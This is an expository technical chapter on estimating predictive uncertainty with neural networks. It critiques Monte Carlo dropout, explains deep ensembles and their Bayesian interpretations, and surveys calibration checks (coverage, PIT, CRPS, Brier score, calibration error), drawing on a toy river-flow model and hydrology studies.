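In the one-weight example, the exact posterior for θ is a smooth curve around 0.5, with almost no probability near 0. Dropout instead puts 90% of the probability on exactly 0.5 and 10% on exactly 0. The 10% is the dropout rate the modeller chose.

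In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue from such cases that the method is essentially not Bayesian. If a network has P weights and each can drop out separately, the approximation consists of 2^P points. Each point is the same set of trained weights with some set to zero, so the points' positions follow from the design of the method and give no information about the shape of the true posterior. In a test with ten weights and a known answer, dropout produced 1,024 possible functions and gave the true function a probability of zero because it was not among them. The divergence from the exact posterior was infinite for dropout, 3.2 for a mean-field approximation and 0.8 for the best normal approximation.

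The zero probability is the weaker part of this argument, because any finite ensemble, even 50 perfect draws from the exact posterior, gives the true parameter value zero probability unless it happens to contain it. But such draws fall mostly where the posterior is high and approximate it better as their number grows, whereas more dropout passes only reproduce the same fixed set of points more accurately.

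Le Folgoc and colleagues instead interpret dropout as a change to the model. Each weight gets a random switch, whose prior probability of being off equals the dropout rate. The modeller finds a single best value for each weight and draws the switches from their prior, without updating them with the data. This interpretation explains why the spread does not depend on the number of observations, since only the switches vary from pass to pass.

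The derivation by Gal and Ghahramani has a related gap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a distribution on isolated points and a smooth prior is infinite, so they approximate that term. Foong and colleagues remark that the dropout objective is therefore not strictly a variational bound. Users have mostly ignored such doubts. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), for example, still describes test-time dropout as equivalent to variational inference in a Bayesian network.

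### A test on glucose forecasts

A method with a doubtful derivation could still give useful intervals. Tan and McBeth (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, using data from 25 patients with type 1 diabetes whose sensors recorded glucose every five minutes for at least two weeks. A forecast of low glucose half an hour ahead gives the patient time to eat, so the patient needs to know when the forecast is unreliable.

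Tan and McBeth trained three types of network on the first 60% of each patient's record and tested them on the last 20%. They gave each type either dropout or an "evidential" output, which produces the parameters of a whole probability distribution in a single pass. For comparison they added Bayesian ridge regression, a linear model whose posterior has an exact formula. The table shows the results for forecasts 30 minutes ahead. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated and actual coverage of the intervals. The last column is the rank correlation between the stated uncertainty and the size of the error, which would be 1 if greater uncertainty always came with a larger error.

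| Method | Calibration error | Correlation of uncertainty with error |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, three networks | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Evidential output, three networks | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.63 to 0.68 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The dropout intervals were overconfident, meaning that they contained fewer observations than stated, and those of the ridge regression were too wide. Part of the overconfidence may arise because Tan and McBeth took the dropout intervals from the quantiles of the passes and describe no added noise term, although Gal and Ghahramani's formula includes one. A constant noise variance would widen the intervals but not change the order of the forecasts from least to most uncertain, so the correlation between spread and error would stay low. The low correlation is the more serious fault for a patient, because the spread is a poor guide to which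 forecasts will be wrong. The linear model was the least accurate, but its uncertainty estimates ranked its errors better.

*Enhanced Data-Driven Product Development via Gradient Based Optimization* (2026) assumes that raw dropout intervals probably have the wrong coverage and adjusts them afterwards. The user computes intervals between quantiles of the passes at several levels, counts how many held-out observations each level covers, and keeps the level with the desired coverage. This corrects the average width, but the intervals cannot extend beyond the most extreme passes. In the one-weight river model, the passes at x = 4 give only 0 or 2.0, so without a noise term no level would cover the held-out flow of 2.6.

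### Between clusters of data

Many users want the uncertainty to rise where data are missing, including gaps inside the range of the data. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer can't do this with dropout if its units have the common activation φ(a) = max(0, a) and dropout isn't applied to the inputs. The weights into the hidden units are then fixed, and only the units' contributions to the output vary, independently of each other. The variance of the output is therefore a sum over the hidden units of a positive constant times h_j(x)², where h_j(x) is the output of unit j. Along any line through the input space, h_j is zero up to some point and then rises in a straight line, or the reverse, so its square is flat on one side and a parabola on the other. This curve is convex, which means that it never bulges upwards between two points. A sum of convex curves is also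 convex, so the variance can't bulge upwards in a gap between data points.

If the standard deviation across passes is 0.1 at x = 1 and at x = 4, it cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere between them, even if the data contain no storms of those sizes. Changing the optimiser, prior or dropout rate would not remove this limit, but the exact posterior of the same network does not have it. Foong and colleagues fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much more uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters, while dropout and mean-field inference gave as little uncertainty in the gap as near the data.

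Deeper networks are less restricted in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that a network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. In their experiments, however, training did not find the weights that do this, and the standard deviation from dropout between the clusters was often about ten times too small at every depth they tried. When they started training from approximations that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, optimising the variational objective removed it, so the objective is at least partly at fault.

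They then used the uncertainty to choose data, a practical use in which a gap matters. The task was to predict a quantity from 14 inputs in a set of 11,934 records on ship propulsion. Each method started from five random records, then 50 times added the record whose prediction was most uncertain. With exact inference in a very wide network, this reduced the typical error to 0.04, compared with 0.12 for records chosen at random. With dropout and one hidden layer, the error was 0.69, compared with 0.22 for random choice. Dropout beat random choice only with three hidden layers, by about 10%.

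A recent replication on simpler problems, *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025), gave similar results. It fitted models to 15, 50 or 150 points from a wavy curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. The intervals from a Gaussian process and from a sampled Bayesian network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The intervals from dropout, using a network with two layers of 32 units and a 15% dropout rate, had nearly the same width everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, the dropout predictions had large errors in the gap but no extra uncertainty there.

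This partly conflicts with Gal and Ghahramani's own example, a record of carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, in which the spread grew beyond the end of the data. The spread grew only in networks with the activation max(0, a), whose outputs can keep growing with the input, and stayed bounded in networks with an S-shaped activation, which levels off. Djupskås and colleagues also used max(0, a), but in much smaller networks, and they say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method altogether.

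They found that it helped to train the same dropout network several times from different random starting weights and pool the passes. The intervals then widened in the gap much as the Bayesian ones did. The separately trained networks gave similar predictions near the data and different predictions where there were no data, so the improvement came from the repeated training, which took several times as much computation.

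## Training several networks and combining them

A deep ensemble relies on repeated training alone and leaves out the dropout. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as an alternative to Bayesian networks that needs few changes to ordinary training:

1. Give the network two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x).
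2. Train it with a proper scoring rule as the loss. This is a score whose expected value is best when the predicted distribution equals the true one.
3. Repeat the training M times, each time from new random weights and with the data in a new random order. Five networks are the recommended default.
4. Average the M predicted distributions with equal weights.

For numerical outputs the usual scoring rule is the negative log-likelihood, which is, apart from a constant,

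½ ln σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises a variance too small for the actual error. For the river model with one constant variance, the loss is smallest when the variance equals the average squared error on the four storms, 0.0325. The model would therefore estimate a noise standard deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.2. A flexible network could pass through all four points and predict almost no noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mention this risk and suggest a prior on the weights as one remedy.

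The average of several normal distributions is not itself normal, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance is easier to use:

μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

The variance formula is again the law of total variance. If two members predict flows of 2.3 and 2.7, each with a noise variance of 0.04, the ensemble predicts 2.5 with a variance of 0.08. Half of that variance comes from the noise and half from the disagreement between the members.

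Many older ensembles, such as those of decision trees, train each member on a random resample of the data. Resampling made the results worse for deep networks, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct observations. The members of a deep ensemble therefore train on the same data and differ only because of randomness in training.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of five networks with test-time dropout on ten regression data sets. The ensembles gave held-out data a higher probability on eight of the ten, though several differences were small. Their typical error was also larger on eight, for example 3.28 against 2.97 on Boston house prices. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute this to training the networks for good probabilities rather than small errors. Some of the gain in probability may come from the learned variance rather than from combining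 networks, since dropout used one noise level for all inputs. The benefit of combining is clearer on ImageNet, where a single network misclassified 22.2% of photographs, five networks 19.1% and ten networks 18.7%.

### Where the disagreement comes from

In the river example, the two gauges agreed in all four storms, so the gradient of the squared error is the same for w₁ and w₂. Training therefore changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its random starting value.

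Suppose one member starts with weights w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = −0.4. Training lowers their sum from 0.8 to the best fit of 0.5, and the weights end at 1.05 and −0.55. Another member starts at −0.3 and 0.6 and ends at −0.2 and 0.7. Both predict a flow of 2.5 for the input (5, 5), but at (5, −5) the first predicts 8.0 and the second predicts −4.5.

If the starting weights come from a standard normal distribution, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the predictions at (5, −5) have one of 7.07. That is exactly the value from the Bayesian posterior with a standard normal prior. But every member fits the sum as 0.5, so its spread is zero instead of 0.037. The table gives the standard deviation of the average flow for an unlimited number of members:

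| Input (x₁, x₂) | Exact posterior | Ordinary ensemble | Ensemble with noise and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| (5, 0) | 3.54 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| (5, −5) | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

The ordinary ensemble has the opposite fault to mean-field inference, which was too uncertain at (5, 5) and far too certain at (5, −5). Its agreement with the posterior depends on the starting distribution. Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give a spread of 0.71 at (5, −5), and weight decay would remove that spread if training ran long enough, because it pulls the difference between the two weights to zero in every member. Deep networks can still disagree under weight decay, since different starts lead to different minima of the loss. With only five members, the estimated spread is typically off by about a third.

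### Noisy targets and anchors

The last column of the table comes from a result that Osband and colleagues prove for linear models with normal noise. For each member, the modeller does the following:

1. Draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior.
2. Add fresh random noise to every observation, with the same variance σ² as the real noise.
3. Find the weights θ that minimise Σ(ỹᵢ − f(xᵢ, θ))² + (σ²/λ)‖θ − θ̃‖².

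Here ỹᵢ is a noisy observation, λ is the prior variance of each weight, and the last term anchors the member to its own draw from the prior. The resulting θ is an exact sample from the posterior. In the two-gauge example, the anchor fixes the difference between the weights at its random prior value. The noise shifts the best-fitting sum of the weights by a different amount in each member, which gives the sum the missing standard deviation of 0.037.

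*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, a 2024 thesis, credits this procedure, called "sample-then-optimise", to Matthews and colleagues (2017). For networks, Osband and colleagues prefer a variant that adds the output of a network with fixed random weights to each member's output, and trains the member so that the sum fits the noisy data. The members agree where there are data and differ elsewhere because their random networks differ. An exact sample is no longer guaranteed, because a network is not linear in its weights.

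It nearly is if the network is very wide. He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from a formula for the function that such a network computes after training with squared error:

f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

X and Y are the training inputs and outputs, and f₀ is the network's random function before training. The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how strongly a training step on the input x′ changes the output at x. The subtracted term corrects the errors of f₀ on the training data. Where Θ(x, X) is small, the trained network's output stays close to f₀(x).

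The result is a Bayesian posterior only if the covariance function of f₀ is a multiple of Θ. In the two-gauge example with standard normal starts, both are x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, so the match at (5, −5) is exact. This posterior assumes data without noise, for which zero spread at (5, 5) would be correct. In a deep network, all layers contribute to Θ, but the covariance of f₀ equals the contribution of the last layer alone, so the starting function varies too little. He and colleagues add a fixed random function with the missing variance to each member, with negligible extra computation. They prove that in the limit of infinite width the predictions are more conservative than those of a standard ensemble.

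### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the chosen class is right and gives it more and more of the weight as data accumulate. An ensemble combines models instead, which can work better if none of them is right.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that deep ensembles approximate a Bayesian average. The members share one architecture and one data set, so, like a Bayesian average, they converge on a single answer as data accumulate. They also argue that the aim is to estimate the predictive distribution, not to describe the posterior accurately. Samples from around one peak of the posterior mostly compute similar functions, so each additional sample contributes little, while separately trained networks tend to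 land on different peaks and contribute more.

They tested this on a small regression problem, using 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks gave predictions closer to the reference than mean-field inference did. The ensemble's distance from the reference shrank quickly as they added networks, while the distance for mean-field inference stayed about the same however many samples they drew. A later comparison on photographs by Izmailov and colleagues gave a similar result.

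*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on ensembles for El Niño, objects that an ensemble does not converge to the true posterior even with infinitely many members, since each member sits at a peak. The two-gauge example agrees: no number of members would raise the spread at (5, 5) above zero. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, design ensembles whose members interact during training, and prove that these converge to a well-defined optimum. Yet such principled schemes have not beaten ordinary ensembles in practice, according to *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*

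*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) defends ensembles as a Bayesian method in which the prior is also learned from the data, by maximising the evidence p(D) over all possible priors. The evidence is highest when the prior puts all its probability on the weights with the highest likelihood. The likelihood is constant across those weights, so the posterior is the same as the prior. An ensemble of perfectly trained networks is one such distribution, so its average is an exact Bayesian average.

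The proof is correct, but it shows little about the quality of the uncertainty. With this prior, θ = 0.5 would be certain after four storms for the river with one weight. With two gauges, any distribution over weights that add up to 0.5 qualifies, even one concentrated on a single point. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors may be too strong and that their result does not identify which one gives the best uncertainty.

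### One larger network instead

Whatever its name, averaging improves the predictions. For squared error the gain has an exact size:

loss of the average = average loss of the members − variance of their predictions

If the observed flow is 2.6, the members that predicted 2.3 and 2.7 have squared errors of 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. The ensemble's prediction of 2.5 has a squared error of 0.01. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the members' predictions, so their disagreement measures how much lower the ensemble's squared error is than the members' average. A single larger network might reduce the error by the same amount without any disagreement.

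In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four standard 18-layer networks with one wider network on CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score, the squared error of the predicted class probabilities, of about 0.084 on the ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected set. Their improvements over one standard network were also correlated across images, at 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones.

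They also examined whether disagreement signals unfamiliar data, using a split of the uncertainty for classification:

uncertainty of the ensemble = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

The uncertainty of one prediction is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the probability of class k. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with an average of 0.34. Averaging the networks' probabilities gives a combined prediction of 0.7 and 0.3, which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The disagreement between the networks is the combined uncertainty minus the average uncertainty, or 0.08.

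In ensembles of five networks, disagreement was larger on unfamiliar images, as the usual account predicts. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, it was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Each member had become less certain on the unfamiliar images, which can also happen with a single network. Exact Bayesian inference does give more disagreement on unfamiliar data at a given noise level. Abe and colleagues therefore advise caution about using an ensemble to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since it is not always easy to train one large network that does as well.

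Later theory supports them for a simplified kind of network. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies networks with random hidden units, in which training changes only the output weights. If each member has more hidden units than there are observations and fits the data exactly, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. A finite ensemble soon comes close to a single network with the same total number of parameters. The variance among members equals the expected squared gap between a member and the infinitely wide network. In general, this variance therefore measures the effect of adding hidden units and has no standard interpretation as uncertainty.

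This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' finding that the wide networks in an ensemble keep disagreeing. The results differ because Dern and colleagues analyse networks whose output weights start at zero, so there is no random function f₀ to survive training, and members differ only in which hidden units they have. In the two-gauge example, members that all start at zero would end at w₁ = w₂ = 0.25 and agree everywhere. Real networks lie between these cases, so an ensemble's disagreement depends on how its members are initialised and trained, and it needs testing before it is treated as epistemic uncertainty.

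Disagreement can still help to rank cases. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, fit a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of class probabilities, to the members' outputs for each input. With two classes, matching the mean p̄ and the variance v of one class's probability gives a total concentration of

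α₀ = p̄(1 − p̄)/v − 1

For the two networks above, p̄ = 0.7 and v = 0.04, so α₀ = 4.25. Members that agreed more closely would give a larger α₀ and a narrower distribution. The distribution's variance was a good guide to which images a program should leave to a person, and it worked better for this than networks with an evidential output. That comparison does not show whether a larger network would do as well.

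### Cost and cheaper variants

An ensemble of M networks needs M times the computation of one network, both for training and for each prediction, and M times the memory. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out that test-time dropout avoids the repeated training, though it also needs several passes per prediction. Users can train the members at the same time on separate machines, so training need not take longer than it does for one network.

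Several variants share work between members. Snapshot ensembles save the network at several points of one training run. In BatchEnsemble, all members use the same large weight matrices, and each member rescales them with a few numbers of its own. MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) fits several small networks inside one large one, which then makes several predictions in a single pass. Abe and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble, MIMO and test-time dropout, and none of them performed better on changed data than a single network of the same accuracy.

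Wilson and Izmailov instead get more predictions without more training. Their method, MultiSWAG, fits a normal distribution to the weights around each trained network and draws 20 networks from each distribution. It predicted better than a plain ensemble on heavily blurred images, but with five trained networks, each prediction takes 100 passes.

A user can also distil an ensemble by training one network to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction. This removes most of the extra computation needed for prediction, but a network trained only on the average does not show how much the members disagreed.

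### Equifinality in deep networks

The members of a deep ensemble have different weights but fit the same data about equally well, which is an example of equifinality. In *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, Beven (2026) doubts a suggestion that optimised deep networks solve the problem of equifinality. Networks have far more parameters than catchment models, and errors in the rainfall and flow data also affect their fit, so other sets of weights should do nearly as well as the chosen one. As far as he knows, no study has looked for such sets.

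Machine-learning researchers call this phenomenon underspecification, and Wilson and Izmailov describe modern networks as "underspecified" by their data. In a 2020 paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starts and were equally accurate on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The image classifiers differed noticeably on artificially degraded photographs, and the classifiers for eye disease differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. In the two-gauge example, all members predict equally well for storms that reach both gauges, so a test on such storms could not reveal how much they differ for a storm that reaches only one.

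The differences can also appear on familiar data. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained 100 classifiers from different random starts, and the probability of the right class for one photograph of a car varied widely across the classifiers.

There is good evidence for equifinality in the weights of deep networks, but it does not fully answer Beven. These experiments treat the training data as correct, while he asks which models remain acceptable after allowing for errors in the data. Each member of a deep ensemble is also a best fit. In the two-gauge example, every member has weights that add up to 0.5, whereas GLUE with an efficiency above 0.5 accepts any sum from 0.38 to 0.62. An ensemble therefore samples only some of the models that a hydrologist would call behavioural.

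Beven concedes that this matters little for a flood forecast that only has to work under the conditions of the training record, but it does matter when the climate or the catchment changes. He recommends checking the data for errors before modelling, starting with the catchments where deep networks still predict poorly, because hydrologists learn more from these failures than from raising the average score again.

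## Checking the stated uncertainty against new data

Almost every method so far has given a different uncertainty for the one-parameter river model. To find out which is realistic, the modeller has to compare them with observations not used in the fit. There are several ways to do this, and each can miss faults that another reveals.

### Coverage and width

95% intervals with the right coverage contain about 95% of new observations. The table compares the four held-out flows with the exact Bayesian intervals and with the range of the three runs that GLUE kept (θ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6).

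| Rain x | Held-out flow | Bayesian 95% interval | Range of the GLUE runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.58 to 1.42 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.05 to 1.95 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.51 to 2.49 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

The Bayesian intervals contain three of the four flows. The GLUE range contains two, counting the flow of 1.8 on its edge. GLUE misses more flows because its runs leave out the noise. If the modeller adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every run, the 95% limits contain all four flows.

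Four observations give little information about the coverage of the Bayesian intervals. If the intervals had exactly 95% coverage and the four results were independent, at least one flow would still fall outside its interval about 19% of the time. With three hits out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true coverage runs from 19% to 99%. Estimating the coverage to within two percentage points would take about 450 independent observations. The four results are in fact not independent, because an error in θ affects all of them.

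Wide intervals can also have high coverage, since an interval from 0 to 100 would contain every flow. Modellers therefore report the average width as well. Among methods with the right coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most useful.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform tests the whole predictive distribution, whereas coverage at one level tests only two points of it. For each observation, the modeller computes the predicted probability of a value at or below the observed one. If the predictive distributions are right, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the distributions are too narrow, the probabilities pile up near 0 and 1, and if they are too wide, the probabilities cluster in the middle.

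For the four held-out flows, the Bayesian predictions put the probability of a flow at or below the observed value at 0.84, 0.68, 0.91 and 0.99. All four are above 0.5, which suggests that the model predicts too little flow. This is weak evidence, because if the predictions were calibrated and the results independent, all four would still fall on the same side of 0.5 one time in eight.

Hydrologists often plot the share of observations that fall below each predicted quantile, which should follow a diagonal line. Klotz, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation with deep learning for rainfall–runoff modeling*, point out that a useless or faulty model can pass this test. A model that ignores the rain and always predicts the river's overall distribution of flows has a perfect plot. Intervals that are too wide at low flows can also offset intervals that are too narrow at high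 flows in the plot.

### Scoring rules

Proper scoring rules, which the previous section introduced as training losses for ensembles, judge accuracy and stated uncertainty together. The log score is the negative log-likelihood of an observation. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where y is the observation, and Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the predictive distribution. The score is low when the draws lie close to the observation, and the subtracted term keeps it from favouring distributions that are too narrow. For a single-valued prediction the CRPS equals the absolute error. Lower is better for both scores.

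The table shows the results of the checks for all the methods. Every row includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 unless stated otherwise. In the last row, every member of the ensemble has θ = 0.5 and a learned noise of 0.18.

| Method | Flows inside 95% interval | Average width | Average log score | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 3 of 4 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| GLUE runs without noise (full range) | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | infinite | 0.21 |
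| GLUE runs with noise | 4 of 4 | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Bayesian calibration with a discrepancy | 3 of 4 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Dropout, one weight, 10% rate | 3 of 4 | 1.77 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Ensemble of networks | 3 of 4 | 0.71 | 1.13 | 0.22 |

Dropout has the same coverage as the exact posterior, but its intervals are twice as wide. At x = 4 its interval runs from −0.1 to 2.4 and still misses the flow of 2.6. GLUE without noise has an infinite log score because its three runs give most of the observed flows zero probability, but its CRPS is as good as the exact posterior's.

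GLUE with noise has the best scores, but almost all of its lead in log score over the exact posterior comes from the flow of 2.6. Over the other three flows, both methods average −0.13. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes this sensitivity to improbable observations as the main drawback of the log score.

For events that either happen or not, such as floods, the usual rule is the Brier score, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. It splits into three parts:

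Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty here measures how variable the event is. Resolution is higher when the predictions separate cases where the event is common from cases where it is rare. Reliability is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies, so a smaller value is better.

### Calibration error

The expected calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For a classifier, the modeller groups the predictions by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a network is 90% confident in 100 cases and right in 80 of them, and 60% confident in another 100 and right in 60. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.05.

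The measure is popular and easy to understand, but it is not a proper scoring rule. If floods occur on 5% of days, a forecaster who gives a 5% chance every day has no calibration error, even though the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to flood. The result also depends on how the modeller groups the predictions. It is therefore best read alongside a proper score.

### GLUE and Markov chain sampling on twelve rivers

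Franz and Hogue (2011), in *Evaluating uncertainty estimates in hydrologic models*, applied checks from weather forecasting to twelve river basins in the south-eastern United States. They fitted the Sacramento model to ten years of daily flows and tested it on later years, up to 2002. For GLUE, they drew 10,000 parameter sets, kept those with a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency above 0.30, and removed outliers. They compared the result with that of SCEM, an adaptive Markov chain sampler.

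GLUE's parameter values covered almost the whole allowed range, while SCEM's covered less than 30% of it at every site. GLUE's wider limits contained more of the observed flows, and on two rivers most observations fell outside the SCEM limits. SCEM was better at discrimination, meaning it concentrated the probability on the correct flow category (low, middle or high). Neither method was very reliable. Categories with a predicted probability of 40% or more almost always occurred less often than predicted.

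GLUE had a slightly better Brier score than SCEM for floods. SCEM gave floods zero probability on about 95% of days, while GLUE more often gave them some probability. But the score depends heavily on the many days without a flood. On the Leaf and Chunky rivers, the Brier scores were very good even though the median prediction missed the floods altogether.

The ensembles in this test represent only parameter uncertainty, so the narrow SCEM limits have the same fault as the GLUE range in the river example. Adding an error term to the SCEM runs might have changed the comparison. Franz and Hogue wanted to demonstrate the checks, not to choose the better method.

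### Dropout and mixture density networks on 531 rivers

Klotz and colleagues ran a much larger test with recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one day to the next. They trained the networks on ten years of daily data from 531 US basins, validated them on five more years and tested them on the following ten. For every basin and day, they drew 7,500 samples from each method's predictive distribution.

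One method was test-time dropout, and the other three were mixture density networks. These networks output the parameters and weights of several simple distributions, whose weighted sum is the prediction. The prediction can therefore be skewed or have more than one peak. The best version mixed three asymmetric distributions, and its probability plot stayed close to the diagonal.

Dropout gave some of the narrowest distributions, with an average distance of 1.26 between the 10% and 90% quantiles, compared with 1.90 for the best mixture network. But its distributions were too wide for medium flows and too narrow for high flows, where a warning matters most.

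Part of the difference arises because Klotz and colleagues trained the dropout network on squared error and used its passes directly, without a noise term, whereas the mixture networks learned the noise. A 2019 study of soil moisture by Fang and colleagues found that dropout represented uncertainty better when a noise term was added. The test is good evidence against using raw dropout passes as a predictive distribution, but it is less informative about dropout combined with a learned noise model.

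### Temperature scaling and shifted data

When a network's probabilities are too extreme or too cautious, temperature scaling is the simplest repair. A classifier computes a score z for each class and turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all scores by one constant T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If the scores of two classes differ by 3, the more probable class has a probability of 0.95 at temperature T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. The user chooses the T with the best log score on held-out data. Changing T does not affect the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same. This T acts only on the outputs, unlike the temperature in a cold posterior, which changes the distribution over the weights.

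The method works well as long as new data resemble the data used to choose T. To test what happens when they do not, Ovadia and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The table shows the median expected calibration error across the distorted versions and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

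| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

All methods became less reliable as the distortion grew, but the ensembles deteriorated least, and five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling improved calibration on the images but worsened it on a large set of advertising records in which Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced some of the categories. The median calibration error on those records was 0.097 for one network, 0.113 after scaling and 0.085 with dropout, which was the lowest of all the methods. Variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits but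 was hard to train on larger problems, so results on small test sets are a poor guide to how the methods rank elsewhere.

They also doubled the width of the single network, but this did not improve its calibration under strong distortion. Abe and colleagues later found that one wider network could match an ensemble, but they compared the two on a newly collected image set, a milder change than heavy blur.

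Newer tests mostly confirm the ranking. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeats the CIFAR-10 test with an 18-layer network. Ensembles were best on every benchmark, and dropout did better than a single network. But dropout's accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary images to 58% at the strongest distortion, and its calibration error rose from 0.021 to 0.251. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that ensembles of three networks were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever recalibration method the researchers used.

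*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large satellite-image models on images with artificial clouds. In one case, temperature scaling tuned on clear images left the calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before. Ensembles reduced the error under cloud, but a large part remained.

A modeller can build such a test for tables of numbers too. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) holds out the records with the highest or lowest values of two chosen variables for testing. For a river model, this would mean fitting to light and moderate rain and testing on the heaviest storms.

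### Why epistemic uncertainty is hard to check

All these checks compare a predicted distribution of outcomes with actual outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty cannot be checked this way because it cannot be observed directly. The held-out flow of 2.6 at x = 4 is 0.6 above the prediction, and this difference combines noise with an error in θ. Many more storms with the same rain would average out the noise and reveal the error in θ. This single error could show that the stated spread was far too small, but it could not confirm that the spread was right.

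The right amount of epistemic uncertainty also depends on the prior. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets out two requirements rather than a score: epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training data grow, and it should rise when a model gets more parameters. The two-gauge example meets the second requirement, since adding a weight for the second gauge raises the standard deviation from 0.18 to 3.54 for a storm at only the first gauge.

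They trained two-hidden-layer networks of many sizes on growing subsets of three image collections. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the disagreement between members, as Abe and colleagues did, but with the entropy −Σ pₖ ln pₖ in place of 1 − Σ pₖ². The table shows how often this measure moved in the required direction from one size to the next, as a range over the three collections.

| Method | Falls with more data | Rises with a larger network |
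|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 77% to 100% | 0% to 12% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 42% to 100% | 0% to 17% |
| Ensemble with conflicting members | 97% to 100% | 96% to 100% |

For dropout and ordinary ensembles, the measured uncertainty nearly always fell as the networks grew. Dern and colleagues' result for networks with random hidden units suggests that this may happen because wider members are closer to the infinitely wide network and so differ less from each other.

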